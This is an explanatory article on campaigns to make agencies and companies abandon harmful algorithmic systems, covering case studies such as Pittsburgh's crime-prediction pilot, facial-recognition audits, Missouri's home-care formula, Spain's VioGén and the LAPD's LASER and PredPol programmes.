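# Campaigns to shut down harmful algorithmic systems: how they unfold, which tactics are used and how they end

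## What is a campaign to shut down an algorithm?

A campaign to shut down an algorithm is an organised effort to make a police force, public agency, employer or company stop using software that scores, ranks or makes decisions about people. Since the mid-2010s, residents, benefit claimants, students, workers, lawyers and journalists have campaigned against crime-prediction maps, formulas that set hours of home care, tools that sort job applications, an exam-grading model and several chatbots. Some owners gave in within days, while others resisted for years, and many of the contested systems are still in use.

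Strictly, an algorithm is a sequence of steps for carrying out a task, but campaigns to shut one down nearly always target a larger system: the software, the data that go into it, the officials who read its output and the rules for what those officials do next. For this reason, the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, an independent body hosted by the University of Pittsburgh, defined a public algorithmic system as any system, software or process that uses computation to aid or replace government decisions affecting people's rights, opportunities or safety. Private companies can also own algorithmic systems. An algorithmic system may run on hand-written rules or on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data.

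The task force's main example is a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff who take calls about possible child neglect have seen a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something. This one estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. A screener looks at the score and decides whether to open an investigation. Before the tool, staff searched the records by hand, and according to the county's own figures, they turned away 27% of the highest-risk cases and sent 48% of the lowest-risk cases for investigation.

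Every such system has an owner, the organisation that can stop using or developing it. In Allegheny County the owner is the Department of Human Services, which developed the tool with a team from Auckland University of Technology. Many owners instead buy from a vendor, a company that sells the same product to dozens of customers, so if a campaign defeats one owner, the vendor may lose only one contract. The affected people are those the system makes decisions about. They rarely chose it and often do not know it exists.

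### Abandonment, repair and refusal

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. The owner may decide freely, or a court or legislature may force the decision. The definition includes systems that never reached the public; a shutdown is the narrower case in which the owner abandons a system already in use. An agency that lets a contract lapse to save money has not abandoned the system in this sense, because the definition depends on motive. Few owners publish their reasons, so outsiders often have to guess.

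Repair means keeping a system but changing it or the rules for its use. After outside researchers found flaws in its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the American hospital-software company Epic rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different target, and advised each hospital to train it on its own patients. Most research and policy on algorithmic harm favours repair. People who campaign for abandonment reply that some harms do not come from malfunction, and that a facial recognition system that made fewer mistakes would be better at tracking people.

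A campaign to shut down an algorithm explicitly demands that those responsible for it stop using it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) calls making such demands contestation and distinguishes it from resistance, which works around a system. An individual can resist alone, as some Amazon drivers did when they put stickers over the lenses of the AI-powered cameras introduced to watch them. Often, though, individuals have no way to avoid a system. A parent whose neighbour has phoned the child-abuse hotline, for example, cannot opt out of being scored by an algorithm.

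### Audits and false positives

Campaigners who want to show that a system does harm often look for an audit, a systematic test of the system by outsiders or an official body. One audit, Gender Shades, measured how accurately commercial facial recognition products worked across race and gender. Many organisations cited it when they later suspended sales or use of the technology.

Audits of risk scores often report a false positive rate, which is the share of people the system flags among those who will not do what it predicts. Suppose an agency scores 1,000 people, of whom 100 will later do what the system predicts and 900 will not. If the system flags 60 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, its false positive rate is 180 out of 900, or 20%. This is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is 180 out of 240, or 75%. An auditor would also calculate the false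 positive rate for separate groups. If 600 of the 900 live on one side of town and 300 on the other, and the system wrongly flags 90 people on each side, the rates are 15% and 30%, though the overall rate is still 20%.

To do this calculation, an auditor needs to know whom the system flagged and what happened afterwards. The system's owners usually hold those records, and outsiders often cannot run the software.

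### The six phases

Researchers know about shutdown campaigns mostly from case histories, which they assemble from press reports, court papers and official statements. Pi and colleagues compiled 43 cases this way, and Johnson and colleagues compiled 40.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 cases, including 24 in which at least one owner abandoned the system. They drew up a timeline for each campaign and sorted the events into six phases.

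1. Discovery. Outsiders learn that a system exists, or that a system they already knew about does harm. The New York Police Department's dealings with the facial recognition company Clearview AI escaped criticism for months because the police had given no public notice of them.
2. Diagnosis. Critics gather evidence. They may audit the system's output, or they may look into the human decisions behind it, such as whom the owner consulted. Where the owner is a public body, the second kind of inquiry often starts with a records request, a demand for government documents under a freedom-of-information law.
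3. Dissemination. Critics carry their findings to a wider public through the press, social media, petitions or protests. Street protest was uncommon in the 40 cases, and it occurred only where the system was meant for a particular locality, as when tenants in Brooklyn gathered outside their building to oppose their landlord's plan for facial recognition.
4. Dialogue. The owner responds, perhaps in court and perhaps in a comment thread. Some owners deny the harm or attack the person reporting it; others concede almost at once.
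5. Decision. The owner keeps the system as it is, repairs it or abandons it, or else a court, regulator or legislature takes the choice away. Most of the abandonments in the study were the owner's own choice.
6. Death. The owner winds the system down and affected people seek redress, which means reversing past decisions or compensating those whom the system harmed. Most owners did neither. Parts of a dead system may also return under another name or owner, which Johnson and colleagues call reincarnation.

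The order of the phases can vary. In 2019 Jordan's government launched Takaful, a cash-aid programme that used an algorithm to allocate the money. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about it in October 2021. A year later, officials told the organisation that they had already changed the algorithm after complaints, so that it decided only whether a family qualified for aid, not how much it received. Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2023. The government had therefore decided on a repair before the main act of dissemination. The case had no death phase, because the system was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote. Phases can also repeat, since many owners try a repair first and abandon the system later, and some cases skip a phase.

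Johnson and colleagues looked for what very different cases had in common, which meant leaving out much of what made each one turn out as it did. They say they are not offering critics steps to follow. They also worry that owners could learn from the same list, for instance, that it helps to keep a system hidden.

### Pittsburgh, 2016 to 2020

The campaign against predictive policing in Pittsburgh, one of three cases that Johnson and colleagues describe event by event, went through all six phases. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center defined predictive policing as the use of an algorithm to analyse data and predict where a crime will happen, or who will commit one or fall victim to one. The Pittsburgh tool predicted only places. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon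 University developed it with the Pittsburgh Bureau of Police through the university's Metro21 institute. According to the university's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* page, they first marked chronic hot spots, areas with many serious crimes in previous years, and then used a predictive model to find temporary ones that the police might not have known about. The model used 911 calls and reports of crimes with victims, but no data on race, income or individuals. Commanders sent patrols to the places it identified.

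Johnson and colleagues date the start to February 2017 and note that nobody notified the public or involved it in the work. They place discovery in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper evaluating the pilot. That date fits only loosely, because information about the project was already public. Hvistendahl (2016), in *Can Predictive Policing Prevent Crime Before It Happens*, had reported in *Science* that the city was about to try the system in Homewood, a neighbourhood that was 98% Black. In December 2017 the director of Metro21 described the project and its data on the university's website and mentioned that NBC News had covered it (Lightman (2017), in *Stone Soup and Smart Cities*). The city held no hearing and asked no one's opinion, but the pilot was not exactly secret. October 2018 is probably better understood as the month when people prepared to object noticed it.

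Those people were students at Carnegie Mellon. To diagnose the problem, they filed a request under Pennsylvania's Right to Know law. The documents showed that the city had introduced the tool without meaningfully consulting the neighbourhoods it would send police to, but they did not establish whether the tool worked.

The published evidence on that point came from the people who built the system. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a 12-month crossover experiment in which hot spots alternated between receiving extra patrols and serving as the comparison. Serious violent crime fell where officers patrolled on foot but not where they patrolled by car, and the researchers found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests. According to the university's page, the drop was 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic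 ones, with four arrests in 20,000 patrols. A controlled experiment is better evidence than a before-and-after count, even when the builders run it. But an effect that appears only with foot patrols suggests that the officers' presence caused much of the drop, and it is less clear how much the prediction added to what commanders would have chosen anyway.

Dissemination came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis. Students formed the Coalition Against Predictive Policing, held online teach-ins and circulated a petition. The petition, Action Network's *CMU: Confront Racist Policing in Our Community*, was addressed to the university's president, provost and vice president for student affairs, although Johnson and colleagues describe it as a petition to the city with about 3,600 signatures. Organisers of a later campaign, Action Network's *STOP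 SURVEILLING, CMU*, gave the count as 3,573. The petition's organisers wanted the university to end its work on the algorithm and publicly call on the police to stop using it. Their eight demands also covered campus police and military research.

By then the pilot was over. Carnegie Mellon says the project ended in December 2019 and that it no longer shares data with the police. Route Fifty (2020), a news site for state and local officials, reported that the programme had been on pause since that month. But in an update on 10 June, the petition's organisers wrote that the university had changed its project page on the day the petition launched to say that the research had ended in 2019. They added that the police still seemed to be using the results.

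Dialogue began shortly before the petition. At a meeting of the Pittsburgh task force in March 2020, several residents suggested using the predictions to decide where to send help with housing, poverty and joblessness instead of police. In mid-June Mayor Bill Peduto took up the idea in a letter to the task force, suggesting that some hot spots might need a social worker or an outreach team. According to StateScoop's *Pittsburgh considers ban on facial recognition, predictive policing*, the mayor acknowledged that there might be promising results, and evidence that the tool was free of racial bias, that the public had not seen, but said that without openness and consultation the programme "will not and should not achieve meaningful legitimacy". The city thus conceded the students' point about process but did not settle whether the tool was biased. Carnegie Mellon held a listening session on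 26 June.

The decision phase is harder to identify because there were at least two decisions. In June Peduto confirmed that the city had no plans to restart the programme, citing concerns about racial bias. In August councillor Corey O'Connor introduced a bill on predictive policing and facial recognition. He told Pittsburgh City Paper (2020) that the city was using neither technology and that the bill aimed to make the police come to council before any restart. Under the August draft, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances at Title One* (2020), councillors could approve a system only if they found that it did not perpetuate bias, posed no risk to civil rights and agreed with peer-reviewed research.

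Five computer science students and researchers from the city's two big universities told the council that the bill was too weak and asked for an outright ban (Davidson, 2020, *Pittsburgh City Council told facial recognition bill should be stronger*). One of them, the Carnegie Mellon doctoral student David Widder, argued that predictive policing models learn from biased records, such as past arrests, and so send police back to the same Black neighbourhoods in a feedback loop. The university says the Pittsburgh model did not use arrests, which weakens his argument as applied to this tool. But 911 calls can also be biased, because they depend on who phones the police and about whom.

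On 22 September eight councillors voted for the bill and one abstained. Johnson and colleagues overstate the result by calling it a permanent ban. The local newsroom PublicSource reported that the police may acquire or use predictive policing if the council approves, and that in an emergency the public safety director can authorise it for up to 90 days without the council's approval. Davidson (2020), in *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh*, reports that Councillor Ricky Burgess voted in favour but called the bill "window dressing" for the Black community, partly because the police could go on using the state's facial recognition system.

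Johnson and colleagues label this vote as both "decision" and "death", although the tool had already been out of use for nine months. If abandonment means stopping because of harm, the end of the research project in December 2019 does not obviously count, and the mayor's refusal to restart the tool the following June fits better. The campaign may therefore have done more to keep the tool from coming back than to switch it off. Redress was barely an issue because the tool marked places, so there were no individual scores to correct.

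## How are hidden systems found and their harms proved?

The students who opposed Pittsburgh's crime-prediction tool learned of it from a paper by its developers. They then filed a records request and obtained documents showing how the city had introduced it. Critics elsewhere have started from news reports, leaked data, official notices or their own bad experience of a system. The starting point affects what they can prove. A developer's paper usually describes the method and results but leaves out the contract. Someone whose home care the state has cut knows the harm in detail but may not know that a formula caused it.

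### How systems come to light

Most investigations of government systems begin with a records request. A journalist who covers algorithms writes in a guide from Exposing the Invisible, a project that teaches investigative methods, that sending one or several to the right department is almost always the first step. Requests tend to bring back contracts, manuals and correspondence, and with enough of them an investigator can see how a whole market works. As the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) recounts in *Here Comes the Sunshine Week*, it spent two years on requests to American states and collected more than 9,000 documents about automated systems in public benefits programmes. EPIC used them in *Outsourced & Automated*, a 2023 report on how states buy AI.

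Agencies can also stall. In June and July 2025 the American nonprofit Democracy Forward asked four federal agencies for records about the use of AI in writing regulations. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the group sued on 1 October, alleging that the agencies had acknowledged the requests but missed the legal deadline for answering. Sometimes the vendor's property rights prevent disclosure. Idaho at first withheld its home-care formula as a trade secret. In Washington, DC, the health-care finance agency refused to put its home-care questionnaire online because its licence from the vendor, interRAI, forbade it, though anyone can buy the questionnaire and its manual from interRAI for $71.95. *Calculated Need*, a study of home-care formulas by Upturn, an American nonprofit that works on technology and justice, recounts that the agency offered to let people read a copy at its office.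 Lawyers for elderly residents pointed out that people who could not leave home would struggle to do so.

Public records laws rarely cover private companies, so outsiders investigating them often depend on insiders or the accidental exposure of data. In 2018 Gizmodo learned from people inside Google that the company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone footage, and reporters later found millions of crime predictions by the vendor PredPol on an unsecured server. Insiders can explain intentions and internal doubts that don't appear in contracts, though each sees only part of a project. Leaked data allow very detailed analysis, but campaigns can't count on getting them.

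Hidden systems would be easier to find if their owners had to disclose them. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the worst result for any indicator in the index. Canada is one of the countries that do. Its federal departments must assess the impact of automated systems that affect decisions about individuals, and publish information about these systems.

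The Dutch government keeps a public register of its algorithms, but *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that the entries are too abstract to mean much to outsiders. An agency can state there that it has done a risk assessment without attaching the assessment, and anyone who wants to read it has to file a records request. The statement alone may give the public a false sense of security.

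To test whether a system does harm, outsiders need at least to see its inputs and outputs, and Johnson and colleagues found that critics often could not. Nobody outside a child-welfare office can run its risk score at will, and in Jordan officials refuse to say which indicators of poverty the Takaful cash-aid formula uses. Critics have found several ways around this, but each leaves something unproved.

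### Testing with chosen inputs

Commercial face-analysis products are among the easiest systems to test, because a customer can submit any photograph and see the result. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each person by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female.

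The three products classified between 88% and 94% of the photographs correctly, but a buyer who saw only these overall figures would not have known how much the error rates differed between groups. The highest error rate for any product was 0.8% among lighter-skinned men and 34.7% among darker-skinned women.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the three companies had updated their products, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, and found that these misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This is decent evidence that publicity prompted the vendors to act, since the two companies that had escaped it had error rates about as high as the other three had before. It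 is weaker evidence that the products improved in general, because the second test used the same photographs as the first.

Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a known person, which is what police do with facial recognition. The objection is correct and limits what the audit can prove. Buolamwini and Gebru also used official portraits, not stills from security cameras, and did not study what officers do with a match. Their results gave people a reason to suspect the matching products too, but finding out how often police arrest the wrong person would require examining police records.

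In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a federal law on it. These announcements came more than two years after the audit, so the protests probably determined when the companies acted, and the audit gave them and their critics a documented reason for the restrictions.

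The commitments have had mixed results since. Amazon extended its pause in 2021 with no end date, but in January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had a project under way to use Rekognition. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometrics platform for the British government that includes face matching. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses a person's sex, which Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, and in 2024 it barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts the audit as a success because it led to fairer products. The sales bans have proved less secure than those improvements, and they would matter more to someone who wants the police to give up facial recognition altogether.

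Ordinary users can run the same kind of test. In 2020 people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic cropping often kept white faces in the frame and cut out Black ones, and they began posting pictures to test it. Twitter published the code, held a contest for outsiders to find biases in it, and stopped cropping pictures with the algorithm.

### Rebuilding a published formula

Missouri's home-care formula is unusual because the state published it before using it. The state's home-care programme pays for help with tasks such as washing and dressing for people who would otherwise need a nursing home. An assessor works through the interRAI questionnaire of more than 250 questions and rates each answer. For dressing, a 0 means that the person manages alone and a 6 means that they depend on others completely. The formula converts some of these ratings into points and compares the total with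 a threshold.

In 2017, Missouri's legislature raised the threshold for care from 21 to 24 points to save money. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services thought the change was excluding some people who needed care, and hired consultants to design a new formula. It also argued that the old criteria, from 1982, no longer fitted modern medicine or an ageing population. The department released a draft of the new formula in December 2018. In a notice titled *Level of Care (LOC) Transformation Project*, Missouri Medicaid Audit and Compliance (MMAC) asked care providers to help review the draft.

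Advocates could now read the formula, but they needed real answers to the questionnaire to tell how many people it would cut off. According to Johnson and colleagues, a coalition of legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. Upturn audited the draft with Legal Services of Eastern Missouri and found that it would disqualify as many as 66% of the people then eligible.

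The figure surprised the department, which had not meant to cut off so many participants. It hired the consulting firm Mercer to test a later version, and in January 2020 Mercer estimated a 19% fall. The department then revised the formula again and estimated that the final version would cut off 8% to 9% of current participants, but it did not audit that version.

From November 2021 the state scored people under both the old and the new formula and accepted anyone who passed either. It dropped the old formula on 1 October 2024. The department's spokesperson said that 7,818 of the roughly 68,000 people on the programme were at risk of losing their care, as KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) reports. That is about 11.5%, somewhat more than the earlier estimate. The spokesperson also said that 7,708 people who would have failed under the old formula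 had qualified since 2021.

So the audit probably spared thousands of people, though it did not stop the formula. It also could not settle whether the new formula was better or worse than the old one, because the 66% counted people who would lose eligibility but not those who would gain it. If the 1,200 patients were not typical of the programme, the true share for the draft could have been quite different. The audit also did not show whether the people who would lose eligibility still needed care, and the two sides disagreed about this. The department said that it was directing help to those with the greatest needs. Jennifer Gundy, who runs a centre supporting 370 people at home in the south-west of the state, expected 18% of her clients to lose their care and most of those people to still need it. She said that advocates might not be able to bring a class action until enough people had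 ended up in hospitals and nursing homes.

Upturn argues that if deciding who needs care were an objective task, each version of the formula would have found a similar share of people eligible. It concludes that the state seems to have adjusted the formula until the number of refusals looked acceptable. That goes a little too far, since later versions may simply have corrected earlier mistakes. A comparison across states is better evidence that the task isn't objective. Upturn obtained the formulas of five jurisdictions that use the same interRAI questionnaire, some through records requests and some from published documents, and ran one real person's answers through all of them. This person had had a stroke, was incontinent, had heart failure and severe pain, and needed a lot of help with housework and shopping. Nebraska and Mississippi would have given them home care. New Jersey, Missouri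 and Washington, DC, would have refused it. In Missouri they scored 9 points, and the new formula required 18.

The differences come from choices that the questionnaire does not dictate. Washington's formula, for example, leaves out whether a person can prepare meals, although the questionnaire asks about it. Missouri applies the same legal criteria to nursing homes and home care, but its home-care questionnaire ignores help with stairs, so someone who needs that help could score higher when applying to a nursing home. Critics can only find such choices by comparing the formula with the questionnaire and the regulations, because running the software would not be enough.

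A published formula also helps individuals. *HCBS PreScreen Instructions* (2022) comes with a spreadsheet that applies Missouri's formula to a client's answers. A care provider can then have a score on file before the state's assessor arrives and use it to dispute a refusal. In a 2024 toolkit for people facing reassessment, the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a joint project of Upturn and other advocacy groups, thanked the department for making the formula public. In its training for providers, the department advised them to "exude confidence" when telling people that they no longer qualified.

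### Asking the people who were scored

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of several risk levels, which helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, a Spanish nonprofit that audits algorithms, offered to examine the system, but the interior ministry refused it access. Eticas instead interviewed women who had been through the process, mostly by phone, and published the results in 2022.

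Eticas spoke to 31 women, most of whom described problems with the questionnaire or with how the police put it to them. It also used official statistics and earlier research, which indicated that officers left the software's rating unchanged in about 95% of cases, even though the ministry presented the software as an aid to the officer's judgement.

The interviews were a good way to learn how the system works in a police station, which no analysis of scores would have revealed, but they could not show how often the scores were wrong. Thirty-one women are too few, those who agree to talk may differ from those who do not, and some of the women whom the system failed may have been killed. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. In 55 of them the software had rated the risk negligible or low. These cases do not give an error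 rate either, because VioGén puts most women in the lower categories, so even a useful score would leave many of the deaths there. To judge the scores, an auditor would need the ratings of all the women assessed and a record of what later happened to them, and preferably the same information for similar women whom officers had assessed without the software. The ministry holds the ratings. It has kept the system, and in January 2025 it introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which no longer has the lowest category.

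Affected people can sometimes supply data as well as testimony. Under European and British data-protection law, individuals can demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes an audit of Uber in which 258 British drivers used this right to contribute records of 1.5 million trips. The researchers found that after Uber brought in dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell and Uber's share rose. An outsider could not have seen this by watching the app, because Uber shows passengers and drivers only their own trips. The audit still depended on volunteers and on what Uber chose to include in its replies to them.

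### Comparing scores with outcomes

The strongest outside tests have come from people who could match an algorithm's scores with what happened next. ProPublica did this for the criminal-risk score COMPAS, using records from a Florida county. Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, did it for that model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) covered 38,455 stays at those hospitals, during which 2,552 patients developed sepsis.

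At the threshold they tested, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, about 18% of all stays. It caught 843 of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. Its false positive rate was 17%. Because sepsis is uncommon, false alarms far outnumbered true ones, and doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so it did little to catch cases that doctors had overlooked. On a common measure of how well a score ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

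Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. That is a fair point about the threshold, but a different threshold would not improve the 0.63, which covers all thresholds. A better objection is that the study covered one hospital system, and the model might do better elsewhere. The researchers also could not tell from past records whether the alerts saved lives or led to deaths. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model by then. Epic later rebuilt it and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. A hospital that does so will need its own test, because the Michigan figures do not apply to the new version.

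### Sharing the work

Many audits cost too much for a single group of claimants or residents, so advocacy organisations have begun to share methods and documents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Lucy Parsons Labs, a Chicago transparency group, publish guides to records requests. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) covers every stage from researching a state system to campaigning and litigation, using methods from Amnesty's own investigations over the previous three years. Upturn's *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub* offers similar guidance on American benefits systems, with Missouri as one of its worked examples. Pi and colleagues recommend more such sharing, and advise campaigners to document harms early and trace which companies supplied a system.

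None of these guides can make an owner hand over data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* examines what owners could safely release. One option is to publish statistics on decisions for each demographic group, with a little random noise added so that nobody can identify an individual. The study found that auditors could still use these figures to measure fairness accurately in a range of ways, but could not find out why a gap existed or check a group that the owner had not included. For that, it suggests secure systems in which auditors analyse the full records without taking them away.

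Even a sound audit may carry little weight in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) distinguishes getting information from turning it into proof that a judge will accept. Turning it into proof takes money and experts, many of whom work for AI companies. In the cases the study examined, these barriers often decided whether a claim could go ahead, and many cases ended or settled before trial.

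## How did campaigns against predictive policing unfold?

Campaigners against predictive policing have different evidence depending on the type of tool. Place-based tools, like Pittsburgh's, forecast where crime will happen, and commanders send patrols there. Person-based tools score or list people whom the police expect to commit a crime or fall victim to one, and officers may then visit, watch or stop them. People on such a list can describe what officers did and can sue over it, while residents of a block marked by a place-based tool usually cannot tell whether a patrol car came because of a forecast, a call to the police or routine. The Los Angeles police used both types at once, and one local group campaigned against both.

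### Records that shape later records

Critics of both kinds rely on the argument that David Widder made in Pittsburgh. Police records list only the crimes that somebody reported or that officers came across, and officers come across more crime where they spend more time.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but last year police patrolled one of them more and recorded 60 cases there and 40 in the other. If commanders now divide their patrols 60 to 40, and a patrol finds about as much dealing in either place, the new records will also split 60 to 40, even though the amount of dealing is the same. If commanders instead send every patrol to the neighbourhood with the higher forecast, the new records will contain no cases from the other.

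*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this process as an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if they find a crime. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the police happen to be, but they did not remove it in the model. Patrols do settle in proportion to actual crime if each discovery counts for less the more often police patrol the place where they made it, so a developer can repair this particular fault, at least in theory.

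*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied the published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial place-based product, to drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. Survey data suggested that drug use varied little across the city, but the algorithm would have sent patrols mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. PredPol has said that it does not forecast drug crime, so the simulation shows what the method does with such records, not what PredPol's customers did with it.

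### Points and boxes in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) designed its person-based programme with a consulting firm, Justice & Security Strategies, funded mostly by federal grants. They called it Operation LASER, for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, and compared it to surgery that removes tumours. According to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the police first used it in September 2011 in Newton, one of the department's 21 geographic Areas, and had extended it to 16 Areas by 2018.

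Analysts in each Area read arrest reports and field interview cards, the notes that officers write after stopping someone. When a name looked relevant, they searched for it in software from the data company Palantir, which draws on many police databases, and added up the person's points.

| Factor | Points at first | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
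| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident with a gun in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts | 1 for each in the last two years | 1 for each in the last two years |

Under the 2017 rules, a man scored 20 points without any arrest for violence if he was on probation, police considered him a gang member, and he had ten countable contacts with officers. A man whose only points came from three arrests for violence in two years scored 15. Each Area had to name the 12 people with the highest scores as its "chronic offenders", even if it had little violence.

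For each person on the list of chronic offenders, an analyst was supposed to produce a bulletin with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Chronic Offenders* (2017), a two-page checklist for analysts, suggests sending these people letters, knocking on their doors and giving their names to patrol officers, who may stop them, interview them and let them go. Officers could fill out another card after such an interview, and the card could add another point to the person's score. Deputy chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept (2018), "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list." LAPD staff later told the inspector general that a contact counted as "quality" only if the card mentioned a gun, which would have made stops much less likely to add points. But none of the documents the department gave him contained this rule, so analysts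 in different Areas may have counted differently.

LASER also targeted places. Analysts mapped gun crime and drew zones around the densest clusters, and officers spent spare time there for nine months or more.

PredPol worked on a shorter cycle. It used ten years of records of the type, place and time of crimes, with no information about individuals, and marked new boxes for each 12-hour period, 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side. In Los Angeles it forecast vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. Its developers borrowed the model from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock raises the chance of others nearby. In the published version, the expected rate of crime in a box at time t is

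μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the box's usual rate and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω governs how quickly the extra risk fades. A box thus ranks high either because it has a long history of theft or because somebody stole a car there last night.

### A request, a lawsuit and a report

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition formed in 2011 to oppose a programme in which officers filed intelligence reports on innocent behaviour such as taking photographs in public. It wanted to abolish LASER rather than reform it. On 10 May 2017 it sent the department a records request for the grant applications, the selection criteria, the list of databases that Palantir searched and every bulletin.

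California law gave an agency ten days to respond to a records request, plus up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*, the department took almost a month to ask for an extension, later promised the records for 29 July, and then sent nothing. The coalition sued on 13 February 2018. The coalition's earlier suit over the photography programme had made the city release hundreds of records and pay about $30,000 in legal fees, according to Government Technology's *Activists File Lawsuit Over LAPD's Predictive Policing Program*.

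After suing, the coalition received the October 2017 checklist, and in May 2018 it published a report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*. People outside the police could now read how the points worked. The coalition also surveyed 300 residents. About three-quarters said police never stopped them, while 2%, or six people, said police stopped them at least 11 times a week. With so few people in that group, the survey is poor evidence of how concentrated stops were, and it could not connect any stop with LASER. The checklist was stronger evidence for the coalition's case because the department had written it.

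The coalition asked for a review by the inspector general, who reports to the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian panel that oversees the LAPD. The board held a special meeting on 24 July 2018, where the coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union and police commanders spoke. It ordered the review on 14 August. Courthouse News reported that Commissioner McClain-Hill already thought the police should stop using the lists.

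### What the inspector general found

The inspector general, Mark Smith, published his review on 12 March 2019. His staff had visited eight Areas and found that they ran the offender programme very differently. Five Areas chose people on informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Four of the eight sent letters to the people they listed. Two did nothing further with their lists, while another told patrol officers to try to contact listed people every day.

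The database held 637 people, 234 of them active. Only 255 had detailed scores. Of these, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime and about half had no arrest involving a gun, although the programme was supposed to find the most violent people in each Area. Another 112 people had no points.

Smith and the campaigners gave different figures on race. The database did not record race, so Smith's staff looked it up for the active cases and found that 53% were Latino, 31% Black and 15% white. He concluded that this roughly matched arrests for serious violent crime since 2012, of which 49% were of Latino people, 34% of Black people and 12% of white people. Campaigners writing for the LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, put the Black share of those targeted at nearly half, in a city where fewer than a tenth of residents are Black. The two figures may cover different people, since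 Smith's left out the 403 inactive cases. Even Smith's figure is more than three times the Black share of the population. His comparison also does not address the campaigners' argument that arrests already reflect where and whom the police choose to watch.

According to the same article, a fifth of the listed people had no earlier arrest or police contact. This is probably a misreading if it is based on the people with zero points, who made up 18% of the database. Smith found that they had zero points because their Areas had picked them without calculating scores.

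He found less harassment than the coalition had described. Officers who tried to check on or watch a listed person failed to find them about 70% of the time. Among the 14 people with the most entries in the database, only 12 face-to-face contacts clearly resulted from the programme, and his staff could link one complaint and one lower-level use of force to it. These counts are probably too low, because about a third of the entries recorded arrests and a seventh recorded stops, and in most cases nobody could tell whether LASER had prompted them. One Area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person named, or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

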